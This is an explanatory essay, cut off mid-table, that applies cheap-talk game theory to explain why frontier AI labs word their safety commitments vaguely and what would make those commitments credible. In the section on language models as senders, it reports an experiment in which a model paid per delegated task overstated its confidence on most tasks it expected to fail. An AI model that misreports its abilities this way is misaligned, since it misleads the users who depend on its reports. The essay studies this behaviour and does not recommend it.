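# Why frontier AI companies' safety commitments are vague, and what would make them credible

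## What AI companies have promised and what makes a promise credible

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, are companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Many publish a safety framework, a policy on how the company will test its models for dangerous capabilities and respond if it finds them. These frameworks deal mostly with disasters rather than everyday faults. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, counts an event as "severe harm" if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars.

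AI companies began writing these safety policies voluntarily. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, with help from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. Twelve had published their policies by the time of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research centre GovAI, the policies served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Even so, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), which compared six ways of governing AI, called voluntary lab commitments "the actually operative governance mechanism for the most capable AI systems in existence".

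### Inside a safety framework

Most frameworks start from capability thresholds, stated levels of dangerous ability at which the lab must strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI sets two for each danger it tracks. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold when it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. It reaches "Critical" when it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or when it can carry out the whole production cycle without a human if connected to laboratory equipment.

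Before a release, OpenAI runs automated evaluations on a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, to learn what a determined attacker could extract. OpenAI sets a score for each evaluation in advance, and a model that reaches it may have crossed a threshold. If the results are unclear, OpenAI can order slower work such as laboratory studies. An internal Safety Advisory Group reads the results and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the decision.

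Safeguards come in two main types. Some limit what users can get out of a model, for instance by training it to refuse, monitoring use or vetting customers. Others protect the model's weights, the numbers that make it up, since a thief who has them can run the model without the lab's controls. If the safeguards are not ready in time, the lab is supposed to hold the model back or stop developing it. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for halting development in eight. All twelve included some provision for accountability, such as oversight by a board or a third party. Only seven included a commitment to tests that draw out a model's full abilities. This is a serious gap, because a weak test can make a dangerous model appear to fall below every threshold.

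OpenAI wants "the public, governments, and our industry peers" to trust that it follows its safety policy. Regulators read these frameworks most closely, because California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish one and comply with it. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document explaining how its practices meet Californian and European rules. Business customers want to know whether a supplier might restrict or withdraw a model they depend on, and investors look for anything that could delay a product. Employees can compare the framework with what they see at work. Rivals copy parts of each other's frameworks. OpenAI credits Anthropic for the pair of reports OpenAI prepares on capabilities and safeguards, and Meta for some of its criteria. Rivals also look for signs that a competitor will hold back if they do.

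In game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that depend on what others decide, the lab is a sender, which knows something and chooses what to say about it. A receiver is anyone who reads the statement and acts on it. The lab's private information is whatever it knows and the receiver does not, such as test results, the state of its security, and how much delay it would really tolerate. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which neither side could do better by changing its own conduct alone. In one equilibrium, which is poor for both sides, regulators ignore every safety statement, so labs gain nothing by wording their statements carefully, and because labs word them carelessly, regulators are right to ignore them. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel's 1982 model, the standard account of how much a sender with its own interests will reveal, builds on these terms.

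### Facts, promises and goals

Labs make three kinds of statement about safety, and each can fail in its own way.

When a lab reports a fact, the report is already true or false. In February Anthropic (2026) announced that its model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. The company added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and called for assessments "more subjective than we would like". The announcement gives readers the lab's conclusion and some indication of its confidence, but most of the evidence stays inside the company.

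A promise is about future conduct, so nobody can judge it until the time comes to keep it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) opened with a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. OpenAI similarly promised to withhold very capable models until it has built safeguards.

A lab that sets a goal commits itself to trying, so missing the goal breaks no promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the successor to the 2025 text, describes the targets in the company's published safety roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) similarly describes safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to run, as an "aspirational north star". A lab may still promise something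 about a goal. Anthropic, for example, undertakes to grade its progress in public, so failing to publish the grades would be a breach.

A statement's wording does not always show whether it is a promise or a goal. Under the heading "We will", Anthropic lists an "eyes on everything" state for its internal development, meaning complete logs of all critical work, with AI systems searching them for trouble. That reads like a promise. But Anthropic says it describes these plans more fully in its roadmap, among other places, and it declines to call the roadmap's goals hard commitments, so a reader could reasonably take the statement either way.

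### Three ways of being imprecise

"Vague" is a loose complaint, and critics of the frameworks use it for at least three different things.

A coarse message covers a wide range of situations, so it tells the listener little about which one is true. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in Astra, a model it had not yet released. That statement fits a model that is probably harmless as well as one that almost certainly has those capabilities. A coarse message isn't necessarily evasive. OpenAI was reporting results from the previous few days, and on 1 September, with more evidence, it replaced the statement with a narrower one in *Path to Astra*, saying that the model met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

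A term without a sharp boundary causes a different problem, because two honest people can know all the facts and still disagree about whether it applies. An early critique, the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, singled out the phrase "substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse" in Anthropic's first framework. It argued that because safeguards cost money, a developer that did not follow the spirit of its policy would have a reason to exploit the ambiguity. Such terms are still common. OpenAI promises to "sufficiently minimize" risks, and Anthropic writes of a "strong argument" that misuse will not become "significantly" more likely.

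Companies can word their commitments more precisely, but it is difficult. Anthropic has tried to define when AI has automated AI research. One test is whether its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. Another is whether the pace of AI progress has doubled. In Anthropic's example, a normal year multiplies effective computing power by 9 (three times more hardware, used three times more efficiently), so a year at double pace multiplies it by about 9 × 9, or 81. Even so, Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July, conceding that it "has proven difficult to operationalize". The doubling test still depends on whether it is "plausible" that automation is "substantially" responsible. The Federation of American Scientists, despite its criticism, accepted that the science was too young for full quantification and that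 fixed numbers could encourage developers to tick boxes instead of using judgment.

The remaining kind of imprecision is openly giving the company discretion or an exit. Discretion means the policy names in advance who decides. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, "make the ultimate determination regarding the adequacy of the risk assessment", so an outsider's opinion that the assessment is inadequate has no force under the policy. An exit lets the company change course without breaking its promise. Anthropic's board can amend the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's directors. OpenAI reserves the right, under conditions, to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

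One provision can contain more than one of these. Anthropic guarantees a full external review of a risk report if the report covers "highly capable" models and is "significantly redacted". The company decides whether a model is highly capable. A report is significantly redacted if the officer, the chief executive, the board or the Trust judges that it omits what a reasonable outside researcher would consider important. The Trust's place on that list is a real check, since it can also demand a review on its own initiative. Without the Trust, the company alone would decide whether both conditions were met.

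### Could anyone tell, and would it cost anything?

A promise is credible when outsiders can reasonably believe the lab will keep it, either because keeping it will be in the lab's interest when the time comes or because the lab has made breaking it impossible. To judge a promise, we can ask whether an outsider could tell if the lab had broken it, and whether the lab would be worse off breaking it than keeping it.

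Precise wording helps outsiders detect a breach, but they also need to be able to see whether the company did what it promised. Anthropic's first framework set an exact interval of three months between rounds of testing. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had finished its most recent round three days late, and that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques for bringing out a model's abilities. The lapses were small, but the public learned of them from Anthropic itself, and a less candid company could have kept quiet. By contrast, Anthropic's current policy promises a published risk report every three to six months, and outsiders can check for themselves whether each report appears on time, though publishing on time doesn't show that the report is any good.

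Keeping a promise can delay a company's work and cost it money. OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it hardened its systems, and that its new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity being monitored. A lab must weigh the delay and expense against the fine, lost customers, resignations or new legislation that a breach could bring.

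A little arithmetic connects the two questions. Let *c* be the cost of keeping the promise, *p* the probability that outsiders notice a breach, and *L* the loss to the lab if they do. A lab that cares only about money keeps its promise when

*c* < *p* × *L*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a pause would cost $100 million and outsiders would notice one breach in ten. Pausing then pays only if exposure would cost more than $1 billion. If outsiders would notice one breach in two, the loss need only exceed $200 million. Such a lab has almost no reason to keep a promise that nobody can check (*p* near zero), whatever the penalty, and no reason to keep one if breaches are visible but nobody penalizes them. Some labs' leaders may well keep expensive promises because they believe the danger is real, but outsiders can't observe that belief either, and a lab whose leaders don't share it can publish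 the same promise.

A promise's credibility therefore depends partly on when the company bears its cost. The Federation of American Scientists described the early commitments, including Anthropic's pledge to pause, as "costly signals", actions that a less serious company would find too expensive to imitate. But the pledge would have become costly only if the company had actually paused, so a lab that expected to abandon it could have signed it just as easily.

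### The main commitments by date

- July 2023: OpenAI pledges a fifth of the computing power it has secured so far to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people.
- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI make voluntary promises at the White House, the subject of the Verge article *Meta, Google, and OpenAI promise the White House they’ll develop AI responsibly*.
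- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its first Responsible Scaling Policy, with the pledge to pause. It replaces the policy with a comprehensive rewrite in February 2026.
- May 2024: sixteen companies agree in Seoul to publish safety frameworks.
- April 2025: OpenAI issues the second version of its Preparedness Framework, with a clause on rivals' safeguards. It designates Astra its first Critical model in September 2026.
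- September 2026: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*.
- November 2026: OpenAI announces that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce will assess its models and safeguards from inside the company, under the terms in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

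## The cheap talk model and why safety claims come out coarse

In Crawford and Sobel's game, the sender could be a lab that knows how dangerous its new AI model is, and the receiver a regulator deciding how tightly to restrict it. The lab's message is cheap talk, meaning that it costs nothing to send, binds nobody and can't be checked. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, proved that in equilibrium a sender whose interests differ from the receiver's will report only which of several ranges the truth falls in. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) replaced some incorrect statements in the proof, but the theorem still holds.

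### Why exact figures cannot be believed

Let θ be the true risk, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (the worst anyone thinks possible). Before hearing from the lab, the regulator considers every value equally likely. After hearing from the lab, it chooses a restriction *a* on the same scale. It wants the restriction to match the risk, so its loss is (*a* − θ)². Because the error is squared, missing by 0.2 is four times as bad as missing by 0.1.

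The lab wants a dangerous model restricted more than a safe one, but it always wants less restriction than the regulator would choose with the same information. The difference is the lab's bias, *b*, which both sides know. The lab's ideal restriction is θ − *b*, and its loss is (*a* − θ + *b*)².

Suppose *b* is 0.12 and the true risk is 0.60, so the lab wants a restriction of 0.48. If the regulator believed exact figures, the lab would report 0.48 and get it. If the regulator expected this and added 0.12 to every report, the lab would report 0.36. However much the regulator adds, the lab gains by subtracting another 0.12, so no rule for correcting exact figures is stable.

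Ranges solve the problem by making small lies impossible. If the lab can say only "acceptable" or "dangerous", and the regulator responds very differently to each, a lab that understates its risk gets a much lighter restriction rather than a slightly lighter one. When the risk is high enough, even the lab doesn't want a restriction that light.

### Deriving the ranges

The scale is divided into ranges, or cells. A regulator who knows only the cell does best by choosing its midpoint. If a boundary at *t* has a cell of length *x* just below it and a cell of length *y* just above, the regulator chooses a restriction of *t* − *x*/2 for the lower cell and *t* + *y*/2 for the upper one.

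A lab whose risk is exactly *t* must be indifferent between the two messages. If it preferred one of them, so would labs just across the boundary, and they would switch. With squared losses, the lab is indifferent only when its ideal restriction lies halfway between the two on offer:

*t* − *b* = ½ [(*t* − *x*/2) + (*t* + *y*/2)] = *t* + (*y* − *x*)/4,

which simplifies to

*x* − *y* = 4*b*.

So each cell is 4*b* longer than the next one up the risk scale, which puts the shortest cell at the dangerous end and the longest at the safe end.

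This also limits the number of messages. Suppose there are *N* cells and the shortest has length *s*. The others have lengths *s* + 4*b*, *s* + 8*b* and so on, and together they must fill the scale:

*Ns* + 2*bN*(*N* − 1) = 1.

Since *s* must be positive, *N* cells can exist only if 2*bN*(*N* − 1) < 1. Two cells therefore require *b* to be below 1/4. If the lab wants a restriction lighter than the regulator does by a quarter of the scale or more, only one cell is left. That cell covers everything, so the regulator learns nothing, an outcome economists call babbling. The lab and the regulator may still agree on a good deal, since both want dangerous models restricted more than safe ones, but the lab can't use words alone to show which kind it has.

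Babbling is also an equilibrium at every smaller *b*, since the lab gains nothing from careful wording if the regulator always chooses 0.5. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides would prefer the equilibrium with the most cells if they could choose before the lab learned the risk, but the theory doesn't guarantee that they will reach it.

### Two worked cases

*Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) calculates the cells of the partition with the most messages at several levels of bias, for a sender who wants a higher action than the receiver does. Reversing the scale gives the cells for a lab that wants a lower action.

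| Bias *b* | True risk covered by the message | Share of the scale | Regulator's restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0 to 0.49 | 49% | 0.245 |
| 0.04 | 0.49 to 0.82 | 33% | 0.655 |
| 0.04 | 0.82 to 0.99 | 17% | 0.905 |
| 0.04 | 0.99 to 1 | 1% | 0.995 |
| 0.12 | 0 to 0.74 | 74% | 0.37 |
| 0.12 | 0.74 to 1 | 26% | 0.87 |

At a bias of 0.12, the lab has two believable messages. "Acceptable" covers the lowest 74% of the risk scale, so a lab with a nearly harmless model sends the same message as a lab whose model has a risk of 0.70. "Dangerous" is far more informative because it covers only the top 26%. A lab at 0.80 will voluntarily admit the danger because it would like a restriction of 0.68, which is closer to the 0.87 it gets by saying "dangerous" than to the 0.37 it gets by saying "acceptable".

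Even a small bias makes the lab's messages imprecise at the safe end of the scale. With a bias of 0.04, the lab and the regulator disagree by only 4% of the scale, yet the lab's most reassuring message covers almost half of all possible risk levels.

The exact figures depend on every level of risk being equally likely beforehand. If low risks are more common instead, with a probability density that falls linearly from 2 at θ = 0 to 0 at θ = 1, the boundary between two messages at *b* = 0.12 moves from 0.74 down to about 0.63. Without bias it would be near 0.38, so the bias still makes the reassuring message cover a much wider range of risks. Nobody has measured *b* for a real lab, and these numbers only illustrate the mechanism.

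### Why the lab loses too

Coarse messages don't earn the lab more leniency on average, even though they hide bad news. The regulator knows what range of risk each message covers and sets the restriction at the midpoint, so the average restriction equals the average risk, just as it would if the lab told the truth. The lab also suffers from the mistakes the regulator makes with coarse information.

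The lab's expected loss is *b*² plus the regulator's expected loss. At a bias of 0.12, it is 0.0496, compared with 0.0144 if the lab could report every risk exactly and be believed. At a bias of 0.04, it is 0.0148, compared with 0.0016 under exact reporting, so coarseness makes the lab's loss about nine times as large. Labs with safe models bear much of this loss. At a bias of 0.12, a lab whose model has a risk of 0.10 wants almost no restriction but gets a restriction of 0.37, because it can't distinguish itself from a lab whose model has a risk of 0.70.

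Before it knows its test results, then, the lab would want to commit to reporting them exactly. But a promise to do so is also cheap talk, because if the risk turns out to be 0.60, a lab that the regulator trusts can still get 0.48 by understating the risk, and the regulator knows this. The lab needs a way to bind itself in advance, or evidence that the regulator can check, which outside evaluators can provide.

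### What people do in the laboratory

Economists have tested the theory by paying people to play the game. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003), the working paper behind their 2006 article, reports three sessions with 28 or 32 participants each, mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. A computer drew a number from 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and showed it only to the sender. The sender sent a message about the number, and the receiver chose an action from 1 to 9. Receivers earned most by matching the number, while senders earned most when the action exceeded the number by a fixed gap. Everyone knew the gap, and no two people played together more than once, so nobody could build trust with a partner.

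The table shows how closely messages and actions each tracked the numbers. A correlation of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means no relationship.

| Gap | Predicted messages | Number and message: predicted | Actual | Number and action: predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | every number separate | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 1.2 | "1 or 3"; "5, 7 or 9" | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
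| 2 | "1"; "3, 5, 7 or 9" | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 4 | one message for all | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 |

As the theory mainly predicted, senders revealed less and receivers relied on them less as the gap widened. But at every gap where the theory predicted coarse messages, senders revealed more than it predicted. At the widest gap, where the theory predicted that receivers would ignore every message, the messages were exaggerated but receivers could still learn from them. When senders claimed "5", the true number averaged 3.25, and in 44% of cases it was 1.

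Receivers lost points by trusting too much. At the widest gap, they earned an average of 65.8 points a round, less than the 71.6 they would have earned by ignoring every message, while senders earned 36.9, more than the predicted 29.5. Cai and Wang traced much of this to differences in sophistication. Some senders always told the truth, and some receivers always believed them. Others thought a step further. These senders claimed whatever number they wanted a believer to act on, and these receivers subtracted the gap from the number they were given. Cai and Wang found no clear learning over 31 rounds.

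Later work has found much the same. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found that participants in Taiwan were also more honest than the model predicts. Minozzi and Woon (2025), in *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games*, reviewed 25 years of experiments and found good support for the claim that conflict of interest reduces the information conveyed, but little or none for the cells the model predicts.

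It would be rash to infer that AI labs are more candid than the theory suggests. A company has much more at stake than an undergraduate, and it has lawyers and communications staff to choose its words. But it also has a reputation to protect and employees who may dislike lying, which both favour candour. Competition could make labs less candid too. In *Competition, preference uncertainty, and jamming* (Minozzi and Woon, 2016), two senders with private preferences addressed one receiver at the same time. Senders exaggerated more over time, and communication broke down. Frontier labs are closer to this situation, because they make their claims alongside rivals and no regulator knows their true bias.

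### Language models in the sender's role

Two recent experiments put language models in place of the human sender, and their results seem to conflict. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, play the exact game described above as a sender who wanted a higher action. The models mostly announced the true number plus their bias. At a bias of 0.12, their messages removed about 82% of the uncertainty about the number, while the theory allows 18%. Some of the models could have sent coarser messages. When the researchers told it how many cells to use, Gemini 3.5 Flash named a correct cell in 84% to 99% of its messages.

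The receiver in that experiment was a statistical program, already fitted to the sender's habits, that subtracted the exaggeration. With this receiver, the sender would have done worse by sending a coarse message than by telling the truth, so the result is weak evidence of what a language model would do when vagueness benefits it.

In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) told a language model its true chance of completing a task and paid it a fee whenever a user handed the task over, whether or not it then succeeded. Only the risk of losing the user's trust in the next round discouraged it from overstating its chances. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks that it had been told it would probably fail. Its reporting eliminated 68% of the gains from delegation, mostly because its reports no longer gave users the information they needed.

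Incentives explain much of the difference. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender's ideal action rises with θ, whereas the agent in *The Confidence Game* wanted the same thing from the user whatever the truth was. If a lab wanted the lightest restriction on every model, however dangerous, it would always send the most reassuring message and the regulator would learn nothing. Whether a regulator should listen to unchecked safety claims at all therefore depends on how much the lab itself fears the harm.

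### How well the theory fits claims about facts

Anthropic's announcement that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research looks like the broad message that Crawford and Sobel's model predicts at the safe end of the range. It would be true whether Claude was far below the threshold or just below it. But Anthropic added that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder, which made the message more precise and less reassuring. A company in Crawford and Sobel's equilibrium wouldn't volunteer that. The addition looks more like the behaviour of people in laboratory experiments, who reveal more than the theory predicts, or like a company protecting its reputation.

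The theory predicts that admissions of danger will be narrow, but OpenAI's statement in August 2026 that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra was very wide. However, the theory assumes that the lab knows θ exactly, and OpenAI was still gathering evidence. Cai and Wang also ran sessions in which senders saw only a noisy signal of the number, and the noise made no noticeable difference to the results. But those senders had nothing to gain by waiting for better evidence, whereas a lab in the middle of its tests often does.

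The levels in a safety framework also look like cells. OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" thresholds divide each danger into three ranges. This is weak evidence for the theory, because any organisation that has to attach rules to levels of danger will want only a few levels. In the model, three cells can exist only if *b* is below 1/12, or about 0.083. If a lab's bias were larger and nobody could check its ratings, a regulator would be wrong to assume that each of the three labels conveyed different information.

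The theory doesn't explain why a lab would write "adequate" or "sufficiently minimize", which have no clear boundaries. Each cell in the theory has sharp boundaries, so a message like "between 0 and 0.74" is broad but clear.

### Reading a promise as a message

Many safety commitments are promises about future conduct, so the company has no θ to report. Central banks have a similar problem. Stein (1989), in *Cheap Talk and the Fed*, asked how the Federal Reserve could announce its future policy when it would like to steer the public's expectations and then do something else. Stein treated the announcement as a message about something that already exists, the Fed's goals. The Fed can't state those goals precisely and be believed, but it can credibly give a range.

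A lab's promise can be read the same way. Let *w* be the most profit the lab would give up for the sake of safety itself, beyond what it would sacrifice to avoid being caught. The earlier condition for keeping a promise, that its cost *c* is below the expected loss from a breach, *p* × *L*, then becomes

*c* < *p* × *L* + *w*.

Outsiders can estimate the other terms, at least roughly, but *w* is private. A pledge to pause might carry some information about it.

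Suppose *w* runs from 0 to 1 and the regulator wants to supervise a lab more lightly the higher its *w*. Each lab wants to seem 0.12 more willing to sacrifice than it is. This is the same game with the scale reversed. Every lab with a *w* above 0.26 makes the pledge, and the rest decline. A regulator who hears the pledge should therefore treat the lab as average for those that pledge, at 0.63, whether its true figure is 0.30 or 0.95. In this model, the regulator can use a pledge to rule out the least willing labs, but not to tell a lab that would barely slow down from one that would stop. Sixteen companies agreed to the same text in Seoul, which fits this model, although a negotiated text would have been uniform anyway.

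This reading fails when *w* changes. To use invented figures, a lab might sincerely be willing to give up $500 million when it makes a pledge, but three years later have new investors, a closer rival and much less willingness to sacrifice. The pledge was accurate when the lab made it but no longer is. Often there may be no *w* to report, because the company's leaders have not decided what they would do and will not until they have to.

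Making a public pledge can also change the other terms. Signing raises *L* if employees would resign or a regulator would fine the lab for breaking the pledge. The pledge is then no longer cheap talk, and it may be believable even from a lab with no private concern for safety.

Some promises are meant for rivals and work by coordinating behaviour. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had small language models play repeated games in pairs, with and without a one-sentence message before each round. The non-binding messages cut the rate at which players switched actions from 64% to 19%, and joint cooperation rose by 26 to 30 percentage points, depending on the game. One of the games was the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better in any single round by not cooperating. Small models are a poor stand-in for companies, but the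 experiment illustrates how promises can coordinate behaviour without revealing a hidden fact. A lab that says it will pause if others do may be trying to make a joint pause possible.

Economists who study central banks have also questioned whether ranges are enough. *When and how much to talk*, a working paper on monetary policy, found that imprecise announcements are meaningful only if there is some way to bind the authority. Binding it can have severe drawbacks, because it can then no longer respond freely to what it privately learns. A lab that fixed its safeguards today would have the same problem if its next tests revealed a danger that the old rules didn't cover.

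## Reasons to be vague when one could be precise

Crawford and Sobel's theory explains why people make broad statements with precise boundaries, but not why they use words like "adequate", which have no precise boundaries. *Why is Language Vague?* (Lipman, 2025) argues that standard economic models can't explain the use of such words when speaker and listener want the same thing. Lipman wrote the first version in 1999 and still answers the title's question with "I don't know", which is the entire abstract.

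In Lipman's model, a speaker observes something, such as a man's height, and chooses one word from a limited vocabulary. A listener then acts, and both get the same payoff. "Over six feet" is coarse but precise, while "tall" is vague because it has no sharp boundary. Lipman represents this vagueness as randomness, so the speaker calls a man of a certain height tall on some occasions and not on others.

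Suppose a listener has to find Mr. X among three men at an airport and can see only who is taller than whom. All heights between the shortest and tallest possible are equally likely. With no description, the listener has a one in three chance of picking him. Now suppose the speaker says "tall" with a probability that rises steadily from 0 at the shortest possible height to 1 at the tallest. The listener does best to pick the tallest man on hearing "tall" and the shortest otherwise, and succeeds half the time. If the two agree that "tall" means above the median height, the listener succeeds 58% of the time.

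Lipman proved that some precise language always does at least as well as a vague one. If a speaker gets the best possible result by mixing several ways of using a word, each of those ways must do equally well by itself, because otherwise dropping the worse ones would raise the average. The speaker can therefore use the word in only one of those ways, which makes it precise.

Most of the obvious defences of vague words fail in this model. A speaker who can't measure height exactly can still describe the uncertainty exactly. If "tall" means something different for a newborn, the speaker and listener can agree on a separate cut-off for newborns. Lipman concludes that the models are missing something, not that vague words are useless. *Explaining vague language* (Égré and Spector, 2024) compares Lipman's result with an account in which vague words can be more informative than precise ones. Lipman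 is concerned that this account implicitly assumes speakers find it hard to state their probabilities directly.

A lab can state probabilities, and it can use numbers when it wants to, as OpenAI does in its evaluations. So when a lab writes "adequate" in a public commitment, either its goals differ from its readers' goals or nobody yet knows which precise term to use.

### Several audiences

Regulators, investors, employees and rivals all read the same framework. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) worked out what a speaker can credibly tell two listeners at once. In their model, the speaker knows which of two states is true, and each listener chooses between two actions. The speaker can be honest in public if, in each state, the speaker's gains and losses from honesty with the two listeners add up to at least zero.

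Suppose a lab's new model is either ordinary or powerful enough to be dangerous. The lab wants the regulator to think the model is ordinary and investors to think it is powerful. This table uses invented figures to show what the lab gains when an audience believes the truth instead of a lie.

| True state | Regulator | Investors | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +3 | −1 | +2 |
| Powerful | −2 | +4 | +2 |

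In private, a lab would tell the regulator that every model was ordinary and investors that every model was powerful, so neither audience can believe it. In public, these incentives offset each other, and the lab does best by telling the truth about either kind of model. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline. A second audience can also do harm, which they call subversion. For example, a lab might tell a regulator the truth in private but refuse to do so when a rival is listening.

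Even when honesty would be credible, the lab may prefer to say nothing. Suppose that if the lab reveals nothing, the regulator restricts the model lightly and investors still invest. A lab that stays vague then gets 3 if its model is ordinary and 4 if it is powerful, compared with 2 from being honest in public. In Farrell and Gibbons' own example, two employees are candidates for a promotion, and each will stay if she thinks she has a reasonable chance of getting it. Their boss keeps both by not revealing who will be promoted. A promise to pause "if necessary" could similarly satisfy both employees who want pauses and investors who don't.

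Being vague helps a lab only if uncertain readers do what the lab wants. If the regulator imposed heavy restrictions whenever it learned nothing, a lab with an ordinary model would get a payoff of 0 from being vague and would do better by telling the truth.

Farrell and Gibbons assume that both listeners understand a public statement the same way. *What happens in vagueness* studies messages that one listener can act on and another can't. In its experiments, participants played a game in which a schemer and an accomplice could cooperate to take money from a third player. When a "cop" was watching, schemers were more likely to send the message "Some things are better left unsaid", and the accomplice usually still joined in. A lab has a similar reason to avoid clear statements if it expects a regulator to quote them back to it.

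Rivals can learn from a safety warning even if it contains no technical details. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's April 2026 announcement that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. Defenders learned of the threat, but competitors also learned that such a model was possible. Ding notes that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

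In Ding's model, a lab with verifiable evidence of a danger chooses whether to warn publicly or stay silent. A warning leads defenders to take precautions, but a rival also learns of it. Labs that are further ahead find dangers more often, so the rival may take the warning as a sign of progress and speed up its own research. Labs with a valuable lead lose the most when that happens, so they stay silent more often. The rival knows this and treats a voluntary warning as weaker evidence of progress.

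In Ding's numerical example, 70% of the labs with evidence of danger are advanced. The rival gains by speeding up only if the chance that it faces an advanced lab is above 60%. When a lab's private return from warning is 4 units, 18% of the advanced labs with evidence issue a warning, compared with 28% of the others. The chance that a warning came from an advanced lab is then exactly 60%, so the rival does equally well whether or not it speeds up. It speeds up after 61% of warnings. If it always sped up, more advanced labs would stay silent, and it would no longer gain by speeding up.

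Rewarding labs for issuing warnings can backfire. If a subsidy raises the return to 7 units, more labs issue warnings, but the rival speeds up after every one. Accident risk goes from 0.02 percentage points below what it would be without warnings to 0.08 points above. Without such rewards, voluntary warnings always reduce the risk in the model, because a lab that gains only from preventing the accident wouldn't issue a warning unless the resulting precautions reduced the risk by more than a faster rival increased it. Confidential reporting works better than a larger subsidy. When the return is 4 and labs can also report privately to a somewhat smaller group of defenders, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large.

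The lab in Ding's model can't issue a vague warning, so using the model to explain vague wording requires assuming that such wording could hide the lab's progress while still telling defenders enough to act. That would be difficult, because in the model the rival infers the lab's progress from the fact that it gave a warning at all. The model better supports the prediction that labs will send details privately to those who need them and say little in public.

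### Avoiding an outright lie

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) changes Crawford and Sobel's game so that senders lose more from bigger lies, whether through penalties, the work of falsifying evidence or a dislike of lying. Suppose a lab reports a safety score between 0 and 1 and always wants to look safer. In equilibrium, almost every lab exaggerates. The regulator expects this and marks the scores down, so a lab that reported its true score would look less safe than it is. The regulator can still work out the true scores of the less safe labs, but not those of the safest, which all report 1 because the scale goes no higher.

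Kartik then allowed vague claims, such as "between 0.4 and 0.9", which carry no penalty if the true score is in the range. In the equilibrium Kartik constructed, the regulator responds as if the lab had claimed 0.4, so no lab gains by being vague. A dislike of lying can therefore explain vagueness only if some readers also give vague claims the benefit of the doubt.

Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters (2010) found both in an experiment, reported in *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth*, the working-paper version of their 2011 article. They had 96 people at Tilburg University play a game in pairs for 21 rounds, changing partners each round. Each player either kept 40 points or contributed them to a joint project. One player, the leader, knew the project's value, chose first and in some sessions sent a message about the value. The other, the follower, saw the leader's choice and any message before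 choosing. The table shows what a player earned.

| Project's value | Both keep | Only the other contributes | Only this player contributes | Both contribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 40 | 100 | 30 | 90 |
| 1.5 | 40 | 160 | 60 | 180 |

The truth is inconvenient for the leader when the value is 0.75. Both players do better if both contribute, but a follower who knows the value can earn 10 more points by letting the leader contribute alone. A follower who thinks 0.75 and 1.5 are equally likely does better, on average, by contributing. So a leader who wants the follower to contribute has to hide whether the value is 0.75 or 1.5.

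Some sessions allowed only precise messages ("0", "0.75" or "1.5"). Others also allowed messages that named several values, and blank ones. The researchers called both kinds vague, though a message that names several values is really a coarse one. When the value was 0.75, leaders sent these messages:

| Message | Only precise messages allowed | Vague messages also allowed |
|---|---|---|
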